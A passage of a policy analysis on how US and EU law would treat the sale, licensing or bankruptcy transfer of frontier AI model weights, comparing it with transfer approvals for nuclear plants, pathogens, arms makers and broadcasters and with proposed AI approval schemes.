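| Deal | 2025 RAISE bill | Final RAISE Act and SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Alder sells Birch a copy | Alder | Alder |
| Alder grants an exclusive licence but remains the owner | Alder | Alder |
| Alder assigns all rights and keeps none | Birch | Alder at most, though it no longer has the model |
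| Birch buys Alder | Alder, under Birch's control | Alder, under Birch's control |

Buying the company can even add duties. If Alder earned $200 million last year and Birch earned $2 billion, Alder becomes a large frontier developer when Birch buys it and has to publish a safety framework. This is because Birch is now its affiliate, so their revenues count together. Birch could avoid this by buying only the weights.

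The duties are harder to assign when the buyer fine-tunes the model. Both laws count the original training run and later modifications towards the 10^26 operations, so Birch's altered version is clearly a frontier model, but it is less clear that Birch has "trained" it. The definition of a frontier developer refers to computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that Birch's own training has to reach the threshold. A regulator could reply that all the computing power used to make the model counts, including Alder's.

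New York's penalty clause is also unclear about whether it covers Birch. It applies to "any person" who operates a large frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement "as required by this section". "Any person" alone would include Birch, but the section requires only large frontier developers to file, so the better reading is that Birch has nothing to file and owes no penalty.

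The gap is smaller if the buyer already trains frontier models. Such a company must have a safety framework for its frontier models, and it would struggle to argue that a purchased model wasn't one of them. The definitions therefore mainly miss newcomers, such as an investment fund or a manufacturer, which may have the least experience protecting weights. New York's definition of a "person" also appears to leave out governments.

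SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires California's Department of Technology to assess the definition of "frontier developer" by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and to send the legislature any recommended changes. The department could recommend adding companies that acquire a frontier model.

### Providers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties mainly according to who places a model on the market. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. The Act's recitals mention downloads and physical copies as ways of doing this. If Alder first entered the EU market by selling a copy to Cedar in France, that sale would make Alder the provider.

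Providers of models with systemic risk have the heaviest duties. The Act presumes such risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. These providers must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on. Alder would have trouble protecting Cedar's servers and the copy on them. The European Commission can order a provider to withdraw or recall a model, but Alder couldn't be sure of recovering every copy.

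The Act has no express rule for a company that buys all the rights in a finished general-purpose model. If Cedar did that and sold the model under its own name, it would be marketing a model it had neither developed nor commissioned. The Act's definition of "provider" doesn't settle whether Cedar would be one. A regulator might still treat it as the provider, because otherwise a sale could leave the model without an effective provider.

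The Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a rough test for buyers that modify a model: a buyer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If training Alder's model took 3 × 10^26 operations, Cedar would have to use more than 10^26 operations to become the provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so Cedar could make the model much more dangerous without becoming its provider under this test.

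Under the guidelines, the duties do move to Cedar if Alder clearly excludes the EU from the places where buyers may distribute or use its model, but Cedar still builds the model into a product and sells that product there. The Commission then treats Cedar as the model's provider.

The Act is clearer about finished AI systems for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. A company that puts its own name on such a system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the new provider. The first provider generally has to cooperate and supply the information the new one needs. These rules are closer to New York's abandoned clause than anything in the Act for general-purpose models.

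### Promises that bind one organisation

Some safety duties come from a company's own agreement with officials. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission, controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had examined the plan. Delaware's Kathy Jennings issued a statement of no objection, and California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with the company.

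OpenAI accepted several conditions in return. The foundation appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders. The foundation's safety committee can require precautions and can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Delaware's attorney general receives advance notice of significant corporate governance changes.

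The committee's authority covers OpenAI and the affiliates it controls. If OpenAI sold a copy of its weights to an unrelated company, the committee could probably block the sale by treating it as a release. After a sale, the buyer would have made no promises to the attorneys general, and the committee would have no authority over how the buyer used the weights unless the contract provided for that.

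Buying shares in the corporation would be different, because the company that made the promises would still exist and the foundation would still choose its directors. The notice requirement also fits changes to the organisation better than sales of its assets. Selling the weights alone needn't change OpenAI's governance, so it might not require notice to Delaware.

### How a bankruptcy sale works

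If a developer goes bankrupt, its weights may be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors will want them sold quickly. Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a trustee sell assets outside the ordinary course of business after notice and a hearing. Managers who still run the company under court supervision can do the same.

The judge mainly considers whether the sale has a sound business reason, whether the seller looked properly for buyers, whether the price is fair and whether the buyer acted in good faith. These tests protect creditors, so a judge applying them has no particular reason to examine what the model can do or how well the buyer guards its servers.

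The buyer can usually take the assets "free and clear" of earlier claims if the sale meets one of several conditions. Suppose Alder owes a bank $200 million, with its model weights as collateral, and Birch offers $300 million for the weights. Birch gets the weights free of the bank's claim, and the bank gets its money from the $300 million. A secured lender can also bid the debt it is owed instead of cash, so a bank or an investment fund could end up owning a frontier model.

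Courts have interpreted "free and clear" broadly. In 2003, a federal appeals court held that American Airlines had bought the assets of the bankrupt airline TWA free of employees' discrimination claims and of travel vouchers that TWA had promised in an earlier settlement. Likewise, a safety promise that Alder had made to an attorney general might not bind Birch unless the judge made it a condition of the sale. Laws that apply directly to Birch would still bind it, but Birch may not be a frontier developer under those laws.

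A completed sale is also hard to reverse. If the buyer acted in good faith and no court suspended the sale, an appeal generally can't undo it.

### What a bankrupt developer owns

A free-and-clear order removes other parties' claims, but it can't give the buyer rights the bankrupt company never had. Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* describes such an order as "only as good as the estate's title". The estate is the property and rights the company had when it entered bankruptcy.

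*AI Assets in Bankruptcy* (Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues) distinguishes two kinds of company that depend on someone else's model. One fine-tunes a licensed model and has the resulting files. The other uses a model only through an API, so it has no weights to sell, only an access contract that it may not be able to transfer.

Suppose a company called Birch licenses a model from its developer, Alder, fine-tunes it and then goes bankrupt. Birch's trustee has the fine-tuned weights, but they still contain most of what Alder built. Bankruptcy law overrides many contract terms that forbid a transfer. It makes an exception where other law would let the licensor refuse a new licensee, and courts have applied that exception to non-exclusive patent and copyright licences. If the exception covers Alder's licence, the trustee can't assign the licence without Alder's consent, which in effect gives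 Alder a private power to approve or reject the buyer.

Weights may not fully fit this rule. Baker Donelson notes that companies commonly protect them as trade secrets, if the law protects them at all, and a court would have to decide whether the patent and copyright cases apply. Alder's veto would also be only a legal barrier, because a buyer with the file could run it even if the licence was invalid.

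In some places, Birch couldn't even keep the licence for its own use. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that federal appeals courts disagree:

- In the Third, Fourth, Ninth and Eleventh Circuits, a bankrupt company can't keep a licence without consent if the law would bar it from assigning the licence, even if it has no plan to do so. The Third Circuit includes Delaware and the Ninth includes California.
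- In the First and Fifth Circuits, the bar applies only if the company actually intends to assign the licence.
- A bankruptcy court in New York has taken a middle position, under which a company still run by its managers may keep the licence but a trustee may not.

Chafetz and colleagues exclude companies that provide models they developed themselves, as frontier developers usually do. Such a company has a stronger claim to its weights and needs no other developer's permission to sell them, but its training data licences may restrict what it can do with the model. The weights also lose trade secret protection unless the company can show that it took reasonable steps to keep them secret. Baker Donelson warns that a failing company may have cut its security staff and budget, which would weaken both its legal claim to the weights and its defences against theft.

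Earlier licensees can also keep their rights. If Alder had licensed its weights to Cedar and Alder's trustee then cancelled the agreement, Cedar could keep using the weights as long as it paid the royalties. Baker Donelson thinks this protection probably covers weights that qualify as trade secrets and generally survives a section 363 sale. Every company that had licensed a bankrupt developer's model may therefore still be able to use it after the sale.

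### Which regulators could object

Bankruptcy sales are subject to the same reviews as other sales. CFIUS, for example, can examine a foreign buyer's purchase of a bankrupt US business. In December 2012, the Chinese company Wanxiang won an auction for most of A123 Systems, a bankrupt American battery maker, and CFIUS cleared the purchase the next month. A123 had sold its military business, which did its most sensitive work, separately to an American company.

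Export rules also apply if the trustee sends weights abroad. Competition authorities can still object, but the initial waiting period for a sale by a bankruptcy trustee is 15 days instead of the usual 30. The US Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, can also object, as can state attorneys general who believe a sale would break state law.

If Birch is American and wants only the weights, a regulator worried about misuse has little legal authority to intervene, as in any other domestic sale.

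No bankruptcy trustee is publicly known to have sold a frontier model's weights. Morgan Lewis wrote in June 2026 that there had been "virtually no bankruptcy cases of AI assets" to guide the courts. The best-known case, the software company Builder.ai's, mostly concerned allegations that the company had exaggerated its AI, so the court had little opportunity to decide how to treat a valuable model.

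### The sale of 23andMe's genetic data

The closest precedent for extra scrutiny of a sensitive digital asset is the March 2025 bankruptcy filing of 23andMe, which sold DNA tests and held genetic data from about 15 million customers. Like model weights, the data was easy to copy and would be hard to get back from a careless buyer.

Bankruptcy law already had a special procedure for selling personal information. It grew out of a case in 2000, when the failed online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list after promising never to share it, and the FTC went to court. Congress later limited such sales. A trustee can sell personal information if the sale is consistent with the company's privacy policy. Otherwise, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises it on the sale, and hold a hearing on whether the sale would break other laws.

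In the 23andMe case, the court appointed an ombudsman. The FTC's chairman wrote that a buyer should honour the company's privacy promises, and more than two dozen states sued to stop a sale without customers' consent. The drug company Regeneron first won the auction with a $256 million bid. TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, then offered $305 million. It agreed to keep the existing privacy policy, set up a privacy advisory board and let customers delete their data. Most of the states dropped their objections, but California did not.

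The judge approved the sale to TTAM on 27 June 2025, 96 days after the bankruptcy filing. According to Baker Donelson, he held that state privacy laws still applied in bankruptcy, and that the relevant promise was the formal privacy policy in effect on the day of the filing, not everything the company had written on its website. That policy told customers their data might be sold in a bankruptcy.

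The form of the deal also helped 23andMe argue that it wasn't handing genetic data to an outsider, which several states restrict. The company moved its business and data into a new subsidiary, then sold TTAM the shares in it.

The case is good evidence that a court can add a specialist review to the sale of a sensitive asset without a long delay, and that a buyer may accept conditions to get approval. But the objectors relied on privacy laws and on promises to identifiable customers. People a model might harm usually have no such promise from its developer, and the Bankruptcy Code has no equivalent procedure for dangerous technology.

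An AI developer's records of its users' conversations contain personal information. If Alder went bankrupt, the court might therefore appoint an ombudsman to examine the sale of those records, while the same buyer could acquire the weights without anyone having to assess its security.

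## How do approval rules for nuclear plants, pathogens, arms makers and broadcasters grade transfers?

US authorities have long reviewed transfers in industries where a bad owner could do serious harm or misuse a public privilege. Nobody may take over a nuclear plant or a broadcast licence without the regulator's consent, and laboratories need permission before sending each other dangerous pathogens. Arms makers must give notice before selling the company to a foreign buyer. None of these four procedures has a lighter version for buyers who take only the asset, though two do not cover some asset sales at all.

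### Nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that own and run US reactors. *Transfer of licenses*, a regulation in the government's online edition of federal rules (eCFR), bars anyone from transferring such a licence without the NRC's written consent. The rule also covers involuntary transfers, so if Alder owned a reactor and went bankrupt, the buyer would still need the NRC's consent.

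The NRC's *Procedures for Handling License Transfers* (2017), a manual for its staff, distinguishes direct transfers from indirect ones. In a direct transfer, the plant gets a new owner or operator, as when Entergy sold the FitzPatrick plant to Exelon. In an indirect transfer, the same company keeps the licence but someone else gains control of that company. The current licensee usually applies for consent, but a buyer can also apply if it has the licensee's written agreement or a court order showing its right to the plant.

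An application to transfer a nuclear plant's licence must contain as much about the buyer's identity, finances and technical ability as an application for a new licence. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission check whether the buyer can pay to run and dismantle the plant, whether it has enough insurance, whether foreigners control it, and whether its managers and operators are competent. For an indirect transfer, such as the purchase of the company that owns the plant, they check only whether the new owner would make the existing licensee less qualified.

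This doesn't show that the NRC considers bare assets more dangerous, because the plant's workforce normally comes with it. According to the manual, staff, managers and procedures are expected to stay much the same after either kind of transfer, so most of the review concerns money. A technical reviewer joins only if the deal changes the operator, the staffing or the organisation.

That assumption fails for an asset-only sale of weights, because the people who know the model don't move with it. Selling a copy also adds a second holder, whereas Exelon's purchase of FitzPatrick left a single plant on the same site, under the same safety conditions. If Alder sells Birch a copy of its weights, the sale is more like Alder building a second reactor on Birch's land, for which Birch would need a new licence. The NRC can also judge each buyer against a detailed licence. No US authority licenses frontier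 models, so officials reviewing a sale would first have to decide what a qualified holder is.

The NRC aims to finish its safety evaluation of a license transfer within eight months for an operating light-water reactor, the usual American type, and within twelve months for other reactors and plants being dismantled. Both periods begin when staff accept the application as complete. ExchangeMonitor's *NRC Review of Pilgrim License Transfer to Take 9-12 Months* (2019) reported a similar estimate for the sale of a Massachusetts plant that was about to close. A review of this length could take longer than a frontier model's lead over open models lasts.

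Members of the public have 20 days after the official notice to request a hearing. The model timetable in the NRC's *Appendix B to Part 2* allows 100 days to decide who may take part and on which issues, 30 for the parties to disclose documents, 12 to set a schedule and 45 to begin the oral hearing, for a total of 187 days, or about six months. NRC staff can approve the transfer while a hearing is pending if the commissioners don't object. The timetable may change, because the NRC planned to publish a final rule on contested hearings in October 2026, according to Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

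Foreign ownership used to bar a company outright from getting a reactor licence. This ended plans for new reactors at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland after the American partner withdrew and left the French company EDF as the only applicant (K&L Gates, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). In 2024 Congress exempted owners from 37 countries, including India and the members of the OECD (a group of mostly rich economies), unless certain sanctions apply to them. The NRC (2026) added the exemption to its regulations, effective 7 July.

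Pillsbury notes that the NRC must still make a separate finding on security and safety, and that the ban still applies to more sensitive plants, such as those that reprocess spent fuel or produce plutonium. The new rule doesn't settle how the NRC will treat ownership structures that include investors from countries not on the list. A reviewer of AI deals would face the same problem with investment funds, whose money often comes from many countries.

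### Dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls a list of pathogens and poisons that includes the anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and ricin. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs it with APHIS, the Agriculture Department's animal and plant health service. Under the transfer regulation, which the legal website FindLaw reproduces as of January 2025, a laboratory can generally send a listed agent only to a recipient registered for that agent. One of the two agencies must authorise the transfer first. The same rule applies to sales, loans and gifts.

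The recipient asks for permission for the transfer, according to older instructions from APHIS/CDC. Much of the vetting has already happened by then, since both laboratories normally need to be registered and the Justice Department must have assessed the individuals who handle the agent. The regulation sets no deadline for the agency's answer. An authorisation lasts 30 days but lapses immediately if the facts supporting it change, such as the recipient's registration. The recipient must report the delivery within two business days and alert the agency immediately if the package is 48 hours late.

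Some transfers get lighter treatment because they carry less risk:

- Two laboratories under the same registration need no permission to exchange an agent.
- A sample for testing a laboratory's diagnostic skill needs only a report seven days ahead.
- For toxins in amounts too small for the main rules, the sender has to check and record that the recipient has a legitimate need, and report anything suspicious.

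Pathogens are the closest of the four comparisons because, like model weights, they can be reproduced. A laboratory that receives a live sample can grow more of it, and the sender can keep its own culture. Recalling the sample later would be unreliable, so it makes sense to check the recipient before delivery. A similar rule for weights would let Alder send its model only to companies already registered to hold models of that kind, whatever the contract called the deal.

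The details would apply less well to model weights. Officials can list pathogens by name, but they would have to test each new model to learn what it can do. People may notice the theft of a package because it goes missing, but a file still arrives on time if somebody copies it on the way. The exemption for small amounts would have no equivalent, since one copy of the weights is the whole model.

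The pathogen rule also applies only when the material moves. If Birch bought the company that owned a laboratory and the vials stayed in their freezer, that would not be a transfer under the rule, although the laboratory might have to update its registration. By contrast, the UK's investment law requires clearance for some company purchases but not for asset sales.

### Arms makers

American companies that make or export weapons and other items on the US Munitions List must register with the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC). A registered company must notify DDTC by registered mail at least 60 days before it sells ownership or control of itself, or of any part of its corporate group, to a foreign person. It must report other changes within five days after they happen, including a new American owner, a new director, a new address, and the purchase or sale of a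 subsidiary that makes or exports arms.

DDTC uses the 60 days to decide whether to require a licence for the arms or technical data that would pass to the foreign buyer. It doesn't approve or reject the sale of the company under this rule. The ordinary export rules still apply, so the seller needs approval before it shows the buyer any controlled technical data, even during negotiations. The rules are therefore stricter for selling a foreign buyer only the blueprints, which requires approval, than for selling it the company, which requires only notice.

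The rule gives merging companies a strong reason to report. The new company must list the export licences it wants to keep using, and any it leaves off become invalid.

The procedure is much weaker within the United States. If an American company buys a registered arms maker, DDTC may hear about it only after the sale is complete. A sale of blueprints between two American companies isn't among the events that require notice, though the buyer would have to register before making weapons from them.

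A 60-day notice requirement would be weaker for AI companies than for arms makers. Exporting arms technical data normally requires a licence, but exporting frontier weights no longer does, so the government would learn of a planned foreign purchase but need another power to stop it. If companies gave notice five days after a sale, officials would learn who held a copy, but too late to stop the transfer.

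### Broadcasters

The Communications Act, as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) quotes it, forbids the transfer of a station licence unless the FCC finds that the transfer would serve "the public interest, convenience, and necessity". The same test applies to assignments and transfers of control, though each has its own application form. If Alder owned a radio station and signed its licence over to Birch, that would be an assignment. If Birch bought Alder, Alder would keep the licence and the deal would be a transfer of control.

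The FCC distinguishes deals that change who is actually in control from those that don't. Under its regulation, as published on FindLaw, the parties should apply at least 45 days before the planned completion date, and they can use a short form in six situations. For example, an owner can use it to move the licence into a company they control, and a company can use it to transfer the licence to a wholly owned subsidiary. The form also covers shareholders who leave without a controlling stake changing hands. The parties still need the FCC's consent in all six situations.

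The short form saves only a little paperwork, but it can save more waiting time. The FCC's *Instructions* (2020) estimate that it takes 1.5 to 4.5 hours to complete, compared with 2 to 7 hours in the *Instructions* for a full transfer of control. Under the Communications Act, the FCC must wait 30 days after announcing a full application before granting it, which gives others time to object, but it can immediately grant one that leaves control substantially unchanged. The regulation sets no deadline for a decision.

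Sometimes approval has to come after the transfer. When a broadcast station's owner dies or becomes legally incapable, the successor must apply on the short form within 30 days, according to CustomsMobile's *Application for involuntary assignment of license or transfer of control*.

The FCC is also more cautious about transfers when a broadcaster has a foreign-ownership problem. Under its 2026 guidance, while the broadcaster is petitioning to remedy the problem, staff keep processing routine applications but either attach conditions to an application to transfer the station or put it on hold.

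The short form would be useful for weights, because AI companies reorganise often and a full review of every internal change would waste officials' time. But the risk can change even when the same company keeps control. Alder's wholly owned subsidiary might store the weights on poorly guarded servers or in another country, so applicants using a short form for AI would also have to state where the weights were going.

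The FCC can also ignore the sale of equipment alone, whereas an AI regulator couldn't ignore the sale of weights. The FCC's consent rule covers the licence, so Alder could sell its transmitter without asking. The buyer would need its own licence to broadcast lawfully, and an illegal station can be detected whenever it is on the air. A buyer of weights doesn't need a radio frequency and can run the model in private.

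### What sets the depth of review

| Procedure | Trigger | Who files | What officials examine | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear licence | Transfer of the licence, or of control over its holder | Usually the licensee | Finances, competence, insurance, foreign control | Consent first; target of 8 or 12 months |
| Listed pathogen | Movement of the material to another registered holder | The recipient | Whether both sides are registered for that agent | Permission first; no deadline for an answer |
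| Registered arms maker | Change in the company's ownership or control | The company | For foreign buyers, whether to require a licence for arms or data | Notice 60 days before a foreign sale, or 5 days after other changes |
| Broadcast licence | Assignment of the licence, or transfer of control over its holder | Both parties | Whether the deal serves the public interest | Consent first; apply 45 days ahead |

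Whether the nuclear and pathogen rules apply depends on how hazardous the item is, and most of the review then concerns the recipient's fitness. The arms rule depends mainly on whether the buyer is foreign, and the broadcast rule on whether real control changes. Some sales of an asset alone, such as a transmitter or blueprints sold domestically, are not covered by these rules, but the buyer still needs a licence or registration before putting the asset to its main use. Exempting model weights would be much riskier, because an American buyer can run them without anyone's permission.

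Suppose Congress extended each rule to frontier weights, and Alder then sold a copy of its weights to Birch, another American company. The pathogen rule would require permission before the weights moved. The arms rule wouldn't require even a notice, because Alder itself hadn't been sold. The nuclear and broadcast rules are designed for transfers in which the seller gives up what the buyer gets, so they would fit badly if Alder kept its own copy. If Birch bought all of Alder instead, the nuclear and broadcast rules would require consent and the arms rule would require a notice within five days, but the pathogen rule wouldn't apply unless the weights moved. A law meant to cover both deals would have to apply both when weights move and when control of the company holding them changes.

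All four authorities also start with a list of licensed or registered holders, so they know whom to ask about a transfer and can penalise a holder that doesn't report one. The United States has no such list for model weights, and New York's disclosure statements probably won't cover a company that has only bought a model.

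## Which approval designs have been proposed?

Most proposals for approving frontier AI concern training a model, releasing it to the public or letting foreigners use it, and would need some change to cover a private sale of weights. None of the designs below sets a lighter procedure for selling the weights alone than for transferring the whole organisation, and no other published proposal appears to do so.

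The designs differ in what triggers a review, who decides, what test they apply, how long they have, and whether the company can appeal. Existing US export licensing is a useful baseline. The seller applies to BIS, and a presidential order gives BIS 90 days, not counting certain pauses, to decide the application or refer it to the president. If BIS refuses, the company can appeal within the Commerce Department. But the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's decisions from the court review that Congress normally allows for federal agencies, so a company that sues has to rely on narrower grounds.

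### Licensing developers and approving models

Anderljung and colleagues published their options for regulating frontier AI in 2023, when hardly any government had rules for it. Under the strictest option, a company would need a government licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps to train one, and a regulator would assess applications against safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues did not draft a law, and left details such as deadlines and appeals to legislators. Sam Altman suggested a similar licensing scheme to a US Senate committee in May 2023. A 2025 proposal from the Carnegie Endowment would regulate large AI developers instead of individual models.

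A developer's licence covers a sale of weights only indirectly. If the law required a licence to train a model, a company that had trained nothing could buy weights without one. If it required a licence to deploy a model, the buyer might need one to serve customers but not to run the model privately. To cover both cases, legislators would have to require a licence to hold frontier weights.

*Certified Safe* proposed in 2024 that a developer should need a regulator's permission at two main points, before a large training run and again before deployment. The regulator would continue to monitor the model after deployment. The developer would have to support its application with experiments showing that the model was safe. Because the developer could proceed only with explicit approval, a delayed decision could hold up a model as effectively as a refusal.

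Legislators could extend this scheme to sales by requiring approval before any transfer. The regulator would already know the model and could concentrate on the buyer, but it would need to test the weights without the developer's filters, including after hostile fine-tuning, rather than rely on results from the filtered model. *Certified Safe* lists deployment without permission as one of its scheme's main difficulties. An unapproved private sale would be harder to notice than an unapproved public release.

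OpenAI and Anthropic published competing designs in June 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) goes through OpenAI's design provision by provision. Under that design, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's centre for testing AI models, would have to evaluate a frontier model before its release. CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Large developers would also publish their safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year.

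OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define the "severe risk" that the evaluations are supposed to find. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure two of the dangers the blueprint names: loss of control over AI, and AI systems that speed up their own development. CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies it evaluates. Anthropic's design came eight days after OpenAI's and resembles government certification of aircraft. The government could block a deployment that failed its tests, or reverse one that had already happened.

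OpenAI's evaluation, transparency and audit requirements depend on what a developer builds and releases, not on who owns or holds the model. If Congress extended the evaluation to sales, the government would learn about a dangerous model before it was sold, but the seller could still deliver it whatever CAISI found. Anthropic's design would give the government more power. The power to block could stop a sale if officials used it before delivery, but the power to reverse would be much less useful because the buyer could keep a hidden copy.

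### Choosing who may receive the weights

Some designs focus on the recipient. Under the January 2025 export rule, approval for foreign buyers depended mainly on where they were headquartered and how securely they would store the weights. A stricter design from the same year would allow weight transfers only to licensed and monitored organisations in allied countries.

This design needs the least change to cover a sale, because the transfer itself triggers the check. It resembles the pathogen rules, under which a laboratory can send a listed agent only to a registered recipient. An authority could examine Cedar once, then simply confirm that its licence was still valid when Alder wanted to send the weights. Getting the first licence might take months, but later purchases could be quick. However, a law that applied only to recipients abroad would miss a sale between two American companies.

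The US government used a simpler version for access to Mythos 5, exempting a list of organisations in a letter of 26 June. In the passage that Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Lutnick gives only one test, that he had determined "appropriate safeguards" were in place. A list is easy for a seller to apply because the seller only has to look up the buyer's name.

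If officials removed an organisation from that list, Anthropic could cut off its access to the hosted model. A buyer removed from a list of approved weight holders would keep any weights already delivered and lose only future deliveries, so an authority should be more selective about who may hold weights than about who may use a hosted model.

Reddie sees policymakers shifting from controlling weights, code and hardware to controlling who uses a model and for what. He finds this understandable because he thinks the most important strategic risks come from use rather than possession. His point is convincing for hosted models, since the provider can monitor how customers use them. But once a developer has sold its weights, the buyer can use the model without anyone watching, so an authority that wants to control use has to start by controlling the transfer.

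Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of their weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. He is writing about open models, but a private sale also has an obvious chokepoint, just before the seller first sends the weights. This may be well before the deal is complete. A buyer negotiating to purchase Alder might ask for the weights to test them, and could keep a copy even if the talks failed. A rule should therefore require approval before the first delivery, not just before the sale is complete.

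### Published rules instead of private letters

The June 2026 order against Anthropic led several authors to propose public procedures in place of letters to individual companies. The repealed export category 4E091 had a published threshold based on the number of training operations, but that number doesn't measure what a model can do.

The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends thresholds based on capability. The Commerce Department would publish which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as a national-security emergency rather than a fixable bug, how much notice a company gets, and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law. CAISI would test the models, and BIS could restrict a model only on the basis of a written CAISI finding.

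The Atlantic Council article proposes extra conditions for emergency orders that suspend public access to a model. Officials would need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm and would have to send it to the commerce and intelligence committees of both houses of Congress within 48 hours. The order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it on new evidence. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply with the June order.

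Published capability criteria would suit a sale well, because Alder could check them before looking for a buyer. The emergency conditions would need more change. Birch's copy can't be causing ongoing harm before Birch has it, so officials would have to show that harm was likely. The expiry date is also riskier for a sale. If an order suspending a service lapses too soon, the government can issue another and the developer can switch the model off again, but a new order can't reliably recover weights that Alder delivered after the first one lapsed. An order blocking a sale should therefore last until officials have decided, with a fixed deadline for that decision.

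The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* also accepts that the president may need to restrict a model temporarily. It calls for Congress to grant that power and to require public disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. These safeguards would apply whatever legal authority the president used, and would cover open-weight models. The article doesn't say how dangerous a model must be to justify a restriction or how long the restriction could last. It cites two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these questions.

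The article mainly responds to how the government currently handles releases. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to create a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and stated that it didn't authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 launch at the government's request, announcing the limited preview on 26 June. By 8 July the administration had agreed to a broad launch. According to SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before*, Lutnick personally pressed Altman to get other agencies' agreement even for the limited version.

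The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but didn't publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said in mid-October that the framework was still secret, and that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore also can't tell whether it would apply to a private sale of weights.

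In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) proposes that Congress create an agency to review the security risks of frontier models. The agency would have its own emergency powers, adequate funding and protection against political and industry influence. Over time, the United States and its allies would recognise each other's reviews. In a sale, this could spare Cedar from proving the security of its servers separately to France and the United States, provided both countries tested for the same things.

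The table compares the main designs as their authors wrote them, before any extension to sales.

| Design | What triggers review | Who decides, and by what test | How fast | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged approval (*Certified Safe*) | A large training run, then deployment | A regulator, using experiments that show the model is safe | The developer waits for an explicit yes | Depends on the law that creates it |
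| OpenAI's blueprint | Release of a frontier model | CAISI evaluates severe risks but can't block the release | The developer may proceed after a deadline | Little to appeal, since CAISI can't refuse |
| List of trusted recipients (June 2026) | Access to Mythos 5 by foreign persons | The commerce secretary, if he finds "appropriate safeguards" | Two weeks after the first order | None stated |
| Published criteria for restrictions | A capability on a public list | CAISI makes a written finding, BIS enforces it | Notice set in advance; emergency orders last 30 days unless renewed | A published process |
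| Temporary presidential restriction | A risk that Congress would define | The president, by a test that Congress would set | Temporary, with no stated limit | Courts, and possibly Congress |

### The case against approval

Part of the cost of an approval procedure is the same for every applicant. If testing a model and examining the buyer cost $2 million, for illustration, that would be 0.2 per cent of the price of a $1 billion sale but 10 per cent of a $20 million one. The seller in the smaller sale is more likely to be a small or failing developer. Khan makes a related point about OpenAI's blueprint, arguing that its evaluation and audit requirements act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the frontier class. How much these costs favour established companies depends on where the law sets the threshold and who pays for the tests.

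Established companies could also gain from the rules about buyers. Suppose a bankrupt Alder were allowed to sell its weights only to organisations that already meet demanding security standards. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories in the United States, and if only they qualified, all the eligible bidders would be Alder's competitors. The creditors would get a lower price, and competition authorities might object to the winning bidder. The approving authority could reduce this problem by letting an approved data centre hold the weights for a buyer with less security of its own.

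Delay reduces the value of AI models more than that of most assets, because competitors catch up quickly. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that in May 2026 CAISI judged the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models. In July it found another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, comparable to an American model about six months older. A 90-day review would use up half of a six-month lead, or three-eighths of an eight-month one. A regulator could also be slow because it has too few staff. The Atlantic Council article describes CAISI as underfunded and without a confirmed director, but most of these proposals would give it, or a similar body, much more work.

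Definitions can cause delay too. Khan notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still hadn't settled what counted as reportable. She also warns Congress not to cancel state AI laws before the federal system replacing them is ready, because there would be no working rules in the meantime.

Critics of the current system worry most about political favouritism. According to the Center for American Progress article, without public rules officials could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and refuse it to the Democratic National Committee. They could also hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. A sale would also tempt officials to favour a bidder. If two companies bid for Alder's weights, refusing one would let the other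 buy them, probably at a lower price.

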